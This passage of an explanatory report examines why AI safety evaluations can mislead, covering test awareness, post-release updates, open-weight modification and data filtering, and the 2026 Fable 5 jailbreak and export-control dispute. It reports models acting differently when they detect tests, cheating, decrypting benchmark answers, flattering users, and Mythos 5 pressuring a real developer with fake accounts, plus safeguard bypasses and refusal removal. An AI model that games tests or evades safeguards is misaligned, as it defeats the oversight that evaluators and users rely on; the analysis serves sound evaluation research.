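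The two percentages describe different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 usually ignores its suspicions. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic doesn't report how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A choice shaped by awareness could be a refusal to do something harmful, or just an added remark about the test. To know what difference awareness made, Anthropic would have to compare the choice with what the model would have done if it had believed the situation was real.

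Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had already acknowledged in August, in its list of limitations, that evaluation awareness might be more common than Anthropic believed. What models say about being tested may also become a less reliable sign of how often they recognise tests. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December post, that some of the properties that support monitoring were weakening faster than they had expected. If a model writes down less of its reasoning, it will mention tests less often even if it recognises just as many.

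### When awareness makes a model look safer

The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose the coding assistant deletes files in 10 of every 1,000 tasks that it takes to be real and 1 of every 1,000 that it takes to be tests. Suppose too that it recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5.38% of real tasks for tests, roughly like GPT-5.2 when asked. Its rates will then be

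in testing: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 ≈ 1.1 per 1,000

in real use: 0.0538 × 1 + 0.9462 × 10 ≈ 9.5 per 1,000

With a threshold of 5 per 1,000, the assistant passes easily and then exceeds the threshold almost twofold in use.

OpenAI said in March 2026 that models' awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of alignment tests. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn describes evidence from an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic identified internal patterns that had become stronger during alignment training, many of them associated with tests or with fake and suspicious content. When it suppressed some of these patterns, the model mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more.

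Hobbhahn says this result is what we would expect if awareness had been improving the model's behaviour. It is better evidence than a correlation, because Anthropic intervened and then observed the effect. But the patterns had grown stronger during alignment training, so suppressing them may also have undone part of that training, including parts unrelated to tests.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The Fable 5.2 result is also relevant to Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

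peralice calls the work very tentative. It took only a few days, and the chart covers a single change of wording on a single task, picked because earlier work had suggested it would be the most revealing. There is a further reason for suspicion, though. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of attempts on peralice's full set of tempting tasks, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. Yet it did cheat on an ordinary programming benchmark with exploitable flaws, and it seemed to lie and overclaim about as much as Opus 5.5. The low score may partly mean that Fable 5.2 is good at recognising tasks designed to catch cheating.

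### When awareness makes a model look worse

OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable real situations. If this holds for other tests, a developer could hold back a model that would have met its threshold in use. Swapping the two rates in the file-deletion example illustrates this, with 9.9 deletions per 1,000 in testing and 1.5 in real use.

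Hsu and Arnesen think the gap comes from how a model interprets the test's purpose. It was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. For example, a model might treat a warning as part of a puzzle and look for a clever way around it. To check this, they told the models different things about the test. Saying only that it was a test made no significant difference. Stating its true purpose improved the results substantially, and stating a false one made them substantially worse.

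This fits peralice's result better than it first appears to. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour described the benchmark as a measure of agent behaviour, which nearly states its purpose. That can't be the whole explanation, because Fable 5.1 was given the same line and kept cheating. Newer models may make more use of such a hint.

A model can also do serious harm while believing that nothing is real. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the model's cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

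*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief may therefore have been more an excuse for the attacks than their cause. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies and recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

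Recognising a test can also distort a model's capability score. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. An answer obtained that way counts as a success but is weak evidence of the model's ability to search.

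Since awareness of being tested can push a result either way, a developer can't correct for it with a standard allowance. This is especially awkward when a new model does better than the last. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests following the AISI incident, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement. The improvement should carry over to real use if training is the reason, but users may see little of it if the newer models merely recognised the tests.

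## Systems that change after they are tested

A test result describes a system as it was on the day of the test, even if the model couldn't distinguish the test from ordinary use. Developers keep changing their models after release, and anyone else can change a model once its weights are published.

### What a developer can change

A hosted product combines the model's weights with system instructions, which the model receives at the start of every conversation, and with filters and tools chosen by the company. Changing any of these can change a test result even if the weights stay the same. Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with claude.ai's instructions than without them, so rewriting those instructions could make the published result out of date. Adding a tool can also let a model that could previously only write text take harmful actions, such as deleting a customer's files.

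If a product remembers earlier conversations, each user has a slightly different system. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made its flattery worse, though the company had no evidence that memory did so in general. A tester who starts every conversation with an empty memory would miss those cases.

Developers also replace a model's weights, often without changing its name. In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, each with new training. A test result for "GPT-4o" therefore needs a date to show which version was tested.

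### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

Before release, the update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard sets of questions, including those about behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and measures how they respond, and those users seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

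Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly reported. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of the testers' impressions, and it released the update.

The update reached all users on Friday, April 25, and complaints quickly followed. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

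OpenAI retested the model, but its tests covered other kinds of failure. If it had set thresholds only for hacking and weapons, the update could have met all of them. OpenAI had also checked several changes separately, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial. It now thinks the combination may have caused the problem.

The A/B test was also weak because OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and one of the changes trained the model on those same ratings. Training on them can reward agreeable answers, and a model that has learned to win approval by flattering people will probably do well on a test that measures approval.

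This case shows that a company can miss a large change in the behaviour of a product that millions of people use. Outsiders were even less able to catch the change in advance, because OpenAI expected the effect to be subtle and didn't announce the update. The company has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to block releases over behaviour problems, including on the basis of testers' impressions. The case doesn't show that a routine update can make a model much better at hacking or more willing to help with weapons.

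### Small changes that add up

The flattery was obvious within a weekend. A slower change can escape notice if the developer compares each version only with the one before.

The coding assistant deletes files in 2 of every 1,000 tasks, and its threshold is 5. Suppose its developer updates it every week, and each update raises the deletion rate by 3%. Even a weekly test of 100,000 tasks would find about 200 deletions one week and 206 the next, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But after 31 weeks the rate would reach 5 per 1,000, and after a year it would be about 9.3.

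The developer could catch this by comparing each version's result with both the threshold and the original result. In week 31, the same test would show about 500 deletions, up from 200, an increase too large to be due to chance.

### Learning during use

In these examples, each version stays fixed until the next one replaces it, but that may not always be true. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers continual learning, in which a model's weights change as people use it. In January 2026 it judged that leading models were still some way from doing this at scale.

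Continual learning changes a model's weights. A product that remembers a user's name usually doesn't do this; it stores a note and shows it to the model later. The company can delete the note, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a single lesson from the weights. The model's safety training is also stored in the weights, so new lessons can overwrite it.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses some requests about security flaws. Users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it may gradually refuse less, without anyone attacking it. Something similar happened with GPT-4o, but OpenAI had applied the lessons from user ratings in one batch and had an earlier version to restore. A company whose model learned continuously could save regular copies, but it would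 have to work out when the trouble began to know which one to restore.

Frequent retesting is of limited help, because the model may learn from the tests too. Testing a copy with learning switched off would avoid that, but the result would go out of date as the live model kept changing. The initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version that evaluators tested, and keeping the parts responsible for safety separate from the parts that learn. It says neither idea is fully developed.

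### Copies that the developer doesn't control

When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can run the model without many of its safeguards. The classifiers and the systems that detect misuse and ban accounts run on the developer's computers. Only the refusal training comes with the weights, and anyone who has the weights can remove it.

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) argue that a model's safety evaluation doesn't carry over to modified copies. People may fine-tune a copy, merge it with another model, compress it to run on cheaper hardware or connect it to tools, and they can then publish the result for others to modify again. Each copy is a new system that nobody is required to test before use, and the original developer may not know it exists.

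Some of these changes weaken safeguards by accident. Toh and Jain cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data made a model's safety training less effective. A company that adapts an open-weight model to answer questions about insurance could therefore also make it refuse fewer dangerous requests. Unless the company tests for this, it will probably learn of the problem only after customers encounter it.

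A developer also can't recall weights it has published. OpenAI could replace the flattering GPT-4o for everyone in about a day. If it had published those weights, anyone who preferred the flattering version could have kept it and passed it on. A threshold for an open-weight model therefore has to hold for copies that people will modify years later, with techniques that may not exist yet.

### Refusals and missing knowledge

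Refusal training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, so someone who removes the refusals doesn't have to teach the model biology or chemistry. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing.

Some developers filter dangerous material out of the data used in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model acquires most of its knowledge. If the model never learned the material, removing its refusals helps an attacker much less, because the attacker also has to find the material and train the model on it.

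O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how well this works. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Some models learned from ordinary text, and others from text filtered to remove documents that might teach dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training, many of them harmless, but this didn't noticeably lower the models' scores on unrelated subjects.

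The researchers then trained the filtered models twice through a collection of 24,453 documents about the missing subjects, which took 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted relearning the material throughout, while existing defences added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of the other defences.

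O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. A person who can run 100 already has the computers and skill to run more. The researchers expect an attacker to have more trouble finding good training material than running more steps. The people who built the biology collection and its related datasets and tests spent over $200,000, and truly dangerous material may be harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how much of that material an attacker would need.

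The experiment has other limits. The models were much weaker than the leading ones of the time, and the tests used multiple-choice questions about relatively harmless facts related to biological weapons. The filtered models could also answer questions when the researchers included a relevant passage in the prompt, so a model with web search might look up information it never learned. Someone who can find such a passage can also read it without the model, which reduces the concern, but a capable model may still help a novice understand and combine many passages.

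Filtering may also work only against dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to turn into harmful ones. They suspect that a model needs precise facts to explain a dangerous experiment but can pick up a willingness to insult people from almost anywhere. If so, filtering could help keep a model below a capability threshold but do little to keep it below a misbehaviour threshold.

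### Biological models that relearned what developers removed

Some biological AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Scientists use them to predict how a mutation will affect an organism or to design new proteins. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards in 1.4% of notable biological models that are not language models, compared with 95% of leading language models.

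Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, is one of the exceptions. Its developers excluded from its training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) further trained a 7-billion-parameter version on some of these viruses. After less than an hour of training on one advanced AI chip, it predicted the sequences of a closely related species that was not in the new data about as well as it predicted harmless DNA.

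The new ability didn't extend far. When the missing viruses were more distant relatives, the model improved only modestly in one experiment and not significantly in another. The researchers also tested how well it could predict the effects of mutations, using a correlation that would be 1 for a perfect ranking. About 29 hours of further training raised the correlation from 0.034 to 0.164. Wei, Siegel and Henderson summarize the work in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* and say that even a correlation of about 0.2 is far too low for reliable misuse.

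Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) got a similarly partial result in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*. They trained Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 human-infecting viruses, then tested how well it could predict which mutations would help the virus that causes COVID-19 evade the immune system. That virus was not in its training data. Evo 2 scored 0.59 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. EVEscape, an existing tool built for this task, scored 0.8, so an attacker would do better with EVEscape, at least on this task.

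These studies couldn't compare the retrained Evo 2 with a version trained on the viruses from the start. In an AISI study published in October 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues could make this kind of comparison for ESM-2, a family of protein models. They trained some versions on filtered data and others on unfiltered data, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

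The filter worked well at first. It made the models worse with viral proteins but barely affected their performance on other proteins, and the effect grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, predictions about viral mutations improved only about 36% as much with the filter as without it, while predictions for other proteins improved 99% as much.

Then the researchers trained the filtered models on the missing proteins. Training the largest model until it matched its unfiltered counterpart at predicting protein sequences cost at most $79 in computing. For a model about a fifth of the size, it cost roughly $15. Even training on measurements of non-viral proteins restored part of the lost ability to predict viral mutations. A biologist could therefore weaken the filter's effect while adapting the model for harmless work.

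### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. The attacks are much closer in computing cost than the figures suggest. A defence sounds strong if breaking it takes ten thousand training steps rather than a few hundred, and weak if breaking it costs $79.

| Study and model | Result of further training | Approximate computing |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, language model | Filtered models resisted throughout | 10 hours, $50 |
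| Wei and colleagues, Evo 2 | Predicted a closely related virus about as well as harmless DNA | 0.7 hours, $3 |
| Wei and colleagues, Evo 2 | Partly recovered predictions about mutations | 29 hours, $116 |
| Maiwald and colleagues, largest ESM-2 | Matched the unfiltered model at predicting sequences | 12–20 hours, $47–79 |

The hours are for a single AI chip. Maiwald and colleagues estimated the first dollar figure, and the two for Evo 2 use their price of $4 an hour. Maiwald and colleagues also say that the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* are roughly enough to recover the lost performance, while O'Brien and colleagues report that their models resisted this attack. On either interpretation, an attacker who already has suitable material needs little money for computing.

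Still, about ten hours of training did not teach the filtered language models the knowledge they lacked, while 12 to 20 hours fully restored the largest protein model's performance on its main task. The training material is probably one reason for the difference. Protein and DNA sequences are available in large, well-organised public databases, and the models are tested on predictions about similar sequences. A language model, by contrast, has to learn facts from scientific papers and then use them to answer questions in another form.

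The filtered biological models may also have had less to relearn. Wei and colleagues found that Evo 2's internal activity contained useful information about viral mutations before any further training. When they used a simple method to read that information, the filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered protein model. A model can still work out information about a subject from related documents when documents on the subject itself have been removed.

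However, the ESM-2 models generally needed examples from a particular family of viruses to become good at predicting that family. Maiwald and colleagues find this encouraging because restricting access to the most dangerous data could then keep a filter effective for longer. They also suggest controlling access to the models, but this may become less effective if coding agents can rebuild them from published papers. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that filtering data that is already public tends to slow or deter attackers, not stop them.

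Nobody has run the same attack on both kinds of model, so these explanations are tentative. Size may matter too, since recovery took more resources for larger protein models, and the resources needed could become a substantial obstacle for much larger ones. A developer with a filtered model can't yet assume that either result applies to it.

### Attacking a model before releasing it

A developer can try to find out how dangerous a model could become after release by modifying it beforehand. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss, its pair of open-weight language models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe trying to make the larger model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking.

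They imagined an attacker with expert staff, specialised data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, who could retrain gpt-oss extensively but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best internal training methods. First they trained gpt-oss to refuse almost no unsafe requests, without making it less capable. Then they trained it further in each field.

On one test about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused every question. After the extra training, it scored higher than human experts. The weights were almost the same in both cases, but testing only the released model would have missed the higher score.

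OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) first considers whether an attacker could raise the modified model to "High" capability, the lower of the two levels in OpenAI's policy. The company's safety advisers concluded that the model fell short in both biology and hacking. It scored below o3, an earlier OpenAI model that had also fallen short, on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and led by one point on the other. In hacking, the extra training made little difference, and the model completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints.

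OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would make open-weight models in general much more capable in biology. It found that on most of its tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI hadn't given the other models the same extra training, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them.

This is much better evidence than a test of the unmodified model, because it measures the kind of system that an attacker would build, but it still gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools and small training sets, and they didn't try restoring the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out. They tested a near-final version of the model, which they expected to be about as capable as the released one. A later attacker with better methods might get further, and by then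 OpenAI couldn't withdraw the model.

The study also found that gpt-oss, with refusals removed, did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability. OpenAI had cut some kinds of biological data in gpt-oss's training by about half but had not done so for o4-mini, so this partial filtering seems to have had little effect. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate experiment by Anthropic, in which filtering reduced a model's advantage over guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%.

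Comparing a model with its rivals can also hide a gradual rise in risk. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 on a biology test and serious danger begins at 60. Five releases that each add 4 points would bring the best score to 60, though every developer could truthfully say its own model added little. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well.

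### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, made a similar comparison when it prepared to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro in autumn 2026. Moonshot calls the model its most capable with open weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would extend the limit of what AI can do in cyberattacks.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported on British and American government tests of the previous model, Kimi K3. The testers found that it was worse at hacking than the leading American models, but that its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

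Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and from the practice environments used in later training. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that the released model scored 81% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a version without these measures scored 90.5%. The previous model scored 33%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

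| Model | Score on Moonshot's hacking test |
|---|---|
| Previous model | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts reduced the rise in score from one model to the next by about a sixth, from 57.5 points to 48. Anyone who downloads the released model gets a far better hacking tool than Kimi K3, even without modifying it.

The remaining reduction may also be easier to reverse than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Maier (2026) says in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the model probably retains whatever the base learned about hacking in pretraining. Moonshot also deliberately kept the model's general programming skill, which overlaps heavily with the skill of finding flaws in programs. Adversarial fine-tuning like OpenAI's could show how hard it is to recover the missing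 9.5 points. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by November 4, after which anyone with enough computing power could try.

### The case for releasing weights anyway

Moonshot argues that open-weight models can improve security by letting more organisations check their own software. A hospital or a small software company may not want to send its code to an outside firm, and with its own copy of a model it doesn't have to.

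Toh and Jain, who oppose publishing the weights of the most capable models, list many other benefits. People can adapt a model to languages and fields that large companies neglect, and they depend less on a handful of providers. Researchers can repeat each other's experiments. Much of the evidence about how filters fail comes from outsiders who could download Evo 2 and modify it. O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so that others could study them in the same way.

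Filtering and secrecy also have drawbacks. Black and colleagues point out that a model with little knowledge of viruses may be less useful for designing vaccines, especially in a pandemic. If similar models are already public, a developer that withholds its own may prevent little harm. AISI found that two leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Keeping the best models closed may therefore give defenders only a few months to prepare.

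These arguments are strong for models that would do little damage even with every safeguard removed, but weaker for a model that would exceed a dangerous capability threshold after cheap modification, because its developer could not fix or recall it.

One advantage of published weights over a hosted service is that the user decides when the model changes. A hospital that uses a hosted model may receive an unannounced update, as ChatGPT's users did in April 2025. If it downloads a model instead, it can test that exact copy with its own instructions and tools, then leave it unchanged for as long as it likes.

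## Whether a bypass crosses the threshold: the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

A model that nobody changes can still become more or less dangerous, because the danger depends partly on what people can do without it. An attacker gains a lot from a model that finds a software flaw no other tool can find, but almost nothing once a free scanner can find the same flaw, even though the model's test score hasn't changed. Relying on a threshold means assuming that a given score will keep indicating the same level of danger. Anthropic and the US government disagreed about this assumption in June 2026, three days after a model's public release.

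### What testers had reported by June 9

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Mythos 5 turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in 88.4% of trials. Claude Opus 4.8, the company's best generally available model until then, did so in 8.8%.

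The case for releasing Fable 5 therefore depended on keeping users away from that ability. Its classifiers screened every request, and when they flagged one about cybersecurity, Opus 4.8 usually answered it instead. Before launch, Anthropic and several outside groups tried to get past these safeguards:

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 1,000 hours, 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on one task |
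| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of short tasks, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
| Trajectory Labs | Mainly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one attack to the launch version | Exploited one Firefox flaw; no universal jailbreak |
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions about attacks, then sometimes several steps of an attack |

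Anthropic's launch announcement highlighted 1,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. The participants attacked a different model behind similar safeguards, and they couldn't automate their attacks or go back a step after a block. AISI's result was less reassuring. It couldn't reliably get the model through a complete long task, but it was still trying when Fable 5 came out. AISI also cautioned that the hours it spent didn't measure the strength of the safeguards, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

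Like OpenAI, Anthropic aimed only to make universal jailbreaks slow and costly to develop. It didn't claim that its safeguards were unbreakable, but it expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. A narrow bypass in the first week would be no surprise by that standard, and testers had already found a few.

### From a bypass to a worldwide suspension

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 as soon as it came out. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon reported this to Anthropic.

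On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. He also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

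Accounts of June 12 differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. Just after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter placing both models under export controls.

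According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any export or transfer of the models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The requirement applied even to foreign staff at Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone by about 10 p.m.

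Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the Amazon report with the government and trained a new classifier to block the behaviour it described. On June 26, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. In a June 30 letter quoted by Cyber Security News (2026), Lutnick told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

### The government's case

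The government had not published the June 12 order when Just Security examined it in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). In his letter, Lutnick invoked a power to require licences when there is an unacceptable risk of a product reaching foreign military intelligence, according to Cyber Security News. Anthropic complained that the letter didn't specify the security concern.

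David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, posted a fuller account online on June 13, though it was not an official statement. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said a trusted partner had found a way through the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass is serious if it lets people operate a cyberweapon.

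An administration official told Axios that one company was singled out because other models did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set and so were not national security threats. On this reasoning, how serious a bypass is depends on what the underlying model can do. If the model is dangerous enough, any way around its safeguards calls for action, regardless of what the first person to find it obtained.

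This argument has some merit. The Amazon researchers had used the bypass on a limited set of flaws, so their results were a lower bound on what it could do. Someone who tried it on harder targets might have found flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Officials who learned of the bypass on Thursday could hardly have ruled that out by Friday, and Anthropic itself had warned for months about what such models could do without safeguards.

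But the government had apparently accepted a worse result. AISI had obtained several steps of malicious activity from Fable 5 before launch, and Anthropic published that finding in the system card. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the planned release several times and that nobody objected. If a partial bypass within days of access was enough to justify stopping the model, that justification already existed on June 9.

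It is also unclear what would have satisfied officials. Sacks wanted this particular jailbreak fixed, but according to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. Other concerns may have played a part. The news outlet Semafor reported suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that Senator Mark Warner, who thinks export limits on AI models may sometimes be justified, questioned whether security concerns had motivated this one. Because the government had several possible motives and published no criterion, it is hard to tell what threshold it thought Fable 5 had crossed.

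### Anthropic's case

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws shown in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and previously known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It also argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers would have to stop releasing new ones. That seems right, since AISI had found even universal jailbreaks in every system it tested up to the end of 2025.

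The company published its evidence two and a half weeks later in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had run weaker models on the same code, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model it tested, even the company's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

This is good evidence that the Amazon researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that they couldn't have got elsewhere, but weaker evidence about the bypass itself. A method that works on easy flaws might also work on hard ones, and showing that weaker models can find the easy ones doesn't rule that out. Anthropic says that the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and its classifiers may well have stopped anyone who tried for more, but the comparison with other models can't establish that. Anthropic also reports that researchers at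 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, found both its old and its new safeguards extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's account of a judgment about the safeguards in general, so it doesn't establish how serious this particular bypass was.

### Whether it was a jailbreak at all

Anthropic shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty. She thought she was the only outside expert who had read it. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused their first request but later gave them what she considers ordinary defensive help, including material they turned into scripts for checking whether a repair works.

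Moussouris denies that this was a bypass. Defenders need a model that can find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and she argues that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. Her "test" and Anthropic's "demonstration of an exploit" may be the same thing, since a script that checks a repair may have to trigger the flaw.

Moussouris is well qualified to judge, and she sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the order. But she got the report from Anthropic and publicly campaigned against the controls. About 100 security professionals also opposed the controls in an open letter, which described Mythos-class models as "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Fortune (2026). Moussouris says her colleagues hadn't read the Amazon report, so their letter is useful evidence about what other models can do but not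 about what the researchers did.

Part of this disagreement is about what "bypass" means. Fable 5 declined a request and then gave similar help, so in a narrow sense the researchers got around a safeguard. Moussouris counts something as a bypass only if it yields help that a defender wouldn't ordinarily need. Anthropic takes a middle position, calling the method a bypass, but of a part of the safeguards meant to block harmless work.

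### The classifier margin

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, which it set out in detail after Fable 5's return. It blocks prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power grid. It also blocks "high-risk dual use", which is work that professionals do legitimately but that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, such as developing exploits or finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. The third category, "low-risk dual use", includes finding flaws that other tools can find. The fourth is benign work, such as debugging and installing security updates.

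Anthropic gives its classifiers a margin that includes many low-risk requests and some benign ones, to avoid missing harmful requests. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

An invented example shows the trade-off. A coding service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier scores each from 0 to 1 for how harmful it looks. If the company blocks everything above 0.8, it stops 80 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. If it lowers the cut-off to 0.4 for a wider margin, it stops 98 harmful requests and 20,500 harmless ones. The lower cut-off blocks about 1,100 more harmless requests for each of the 18 additional harmful ones it stops.

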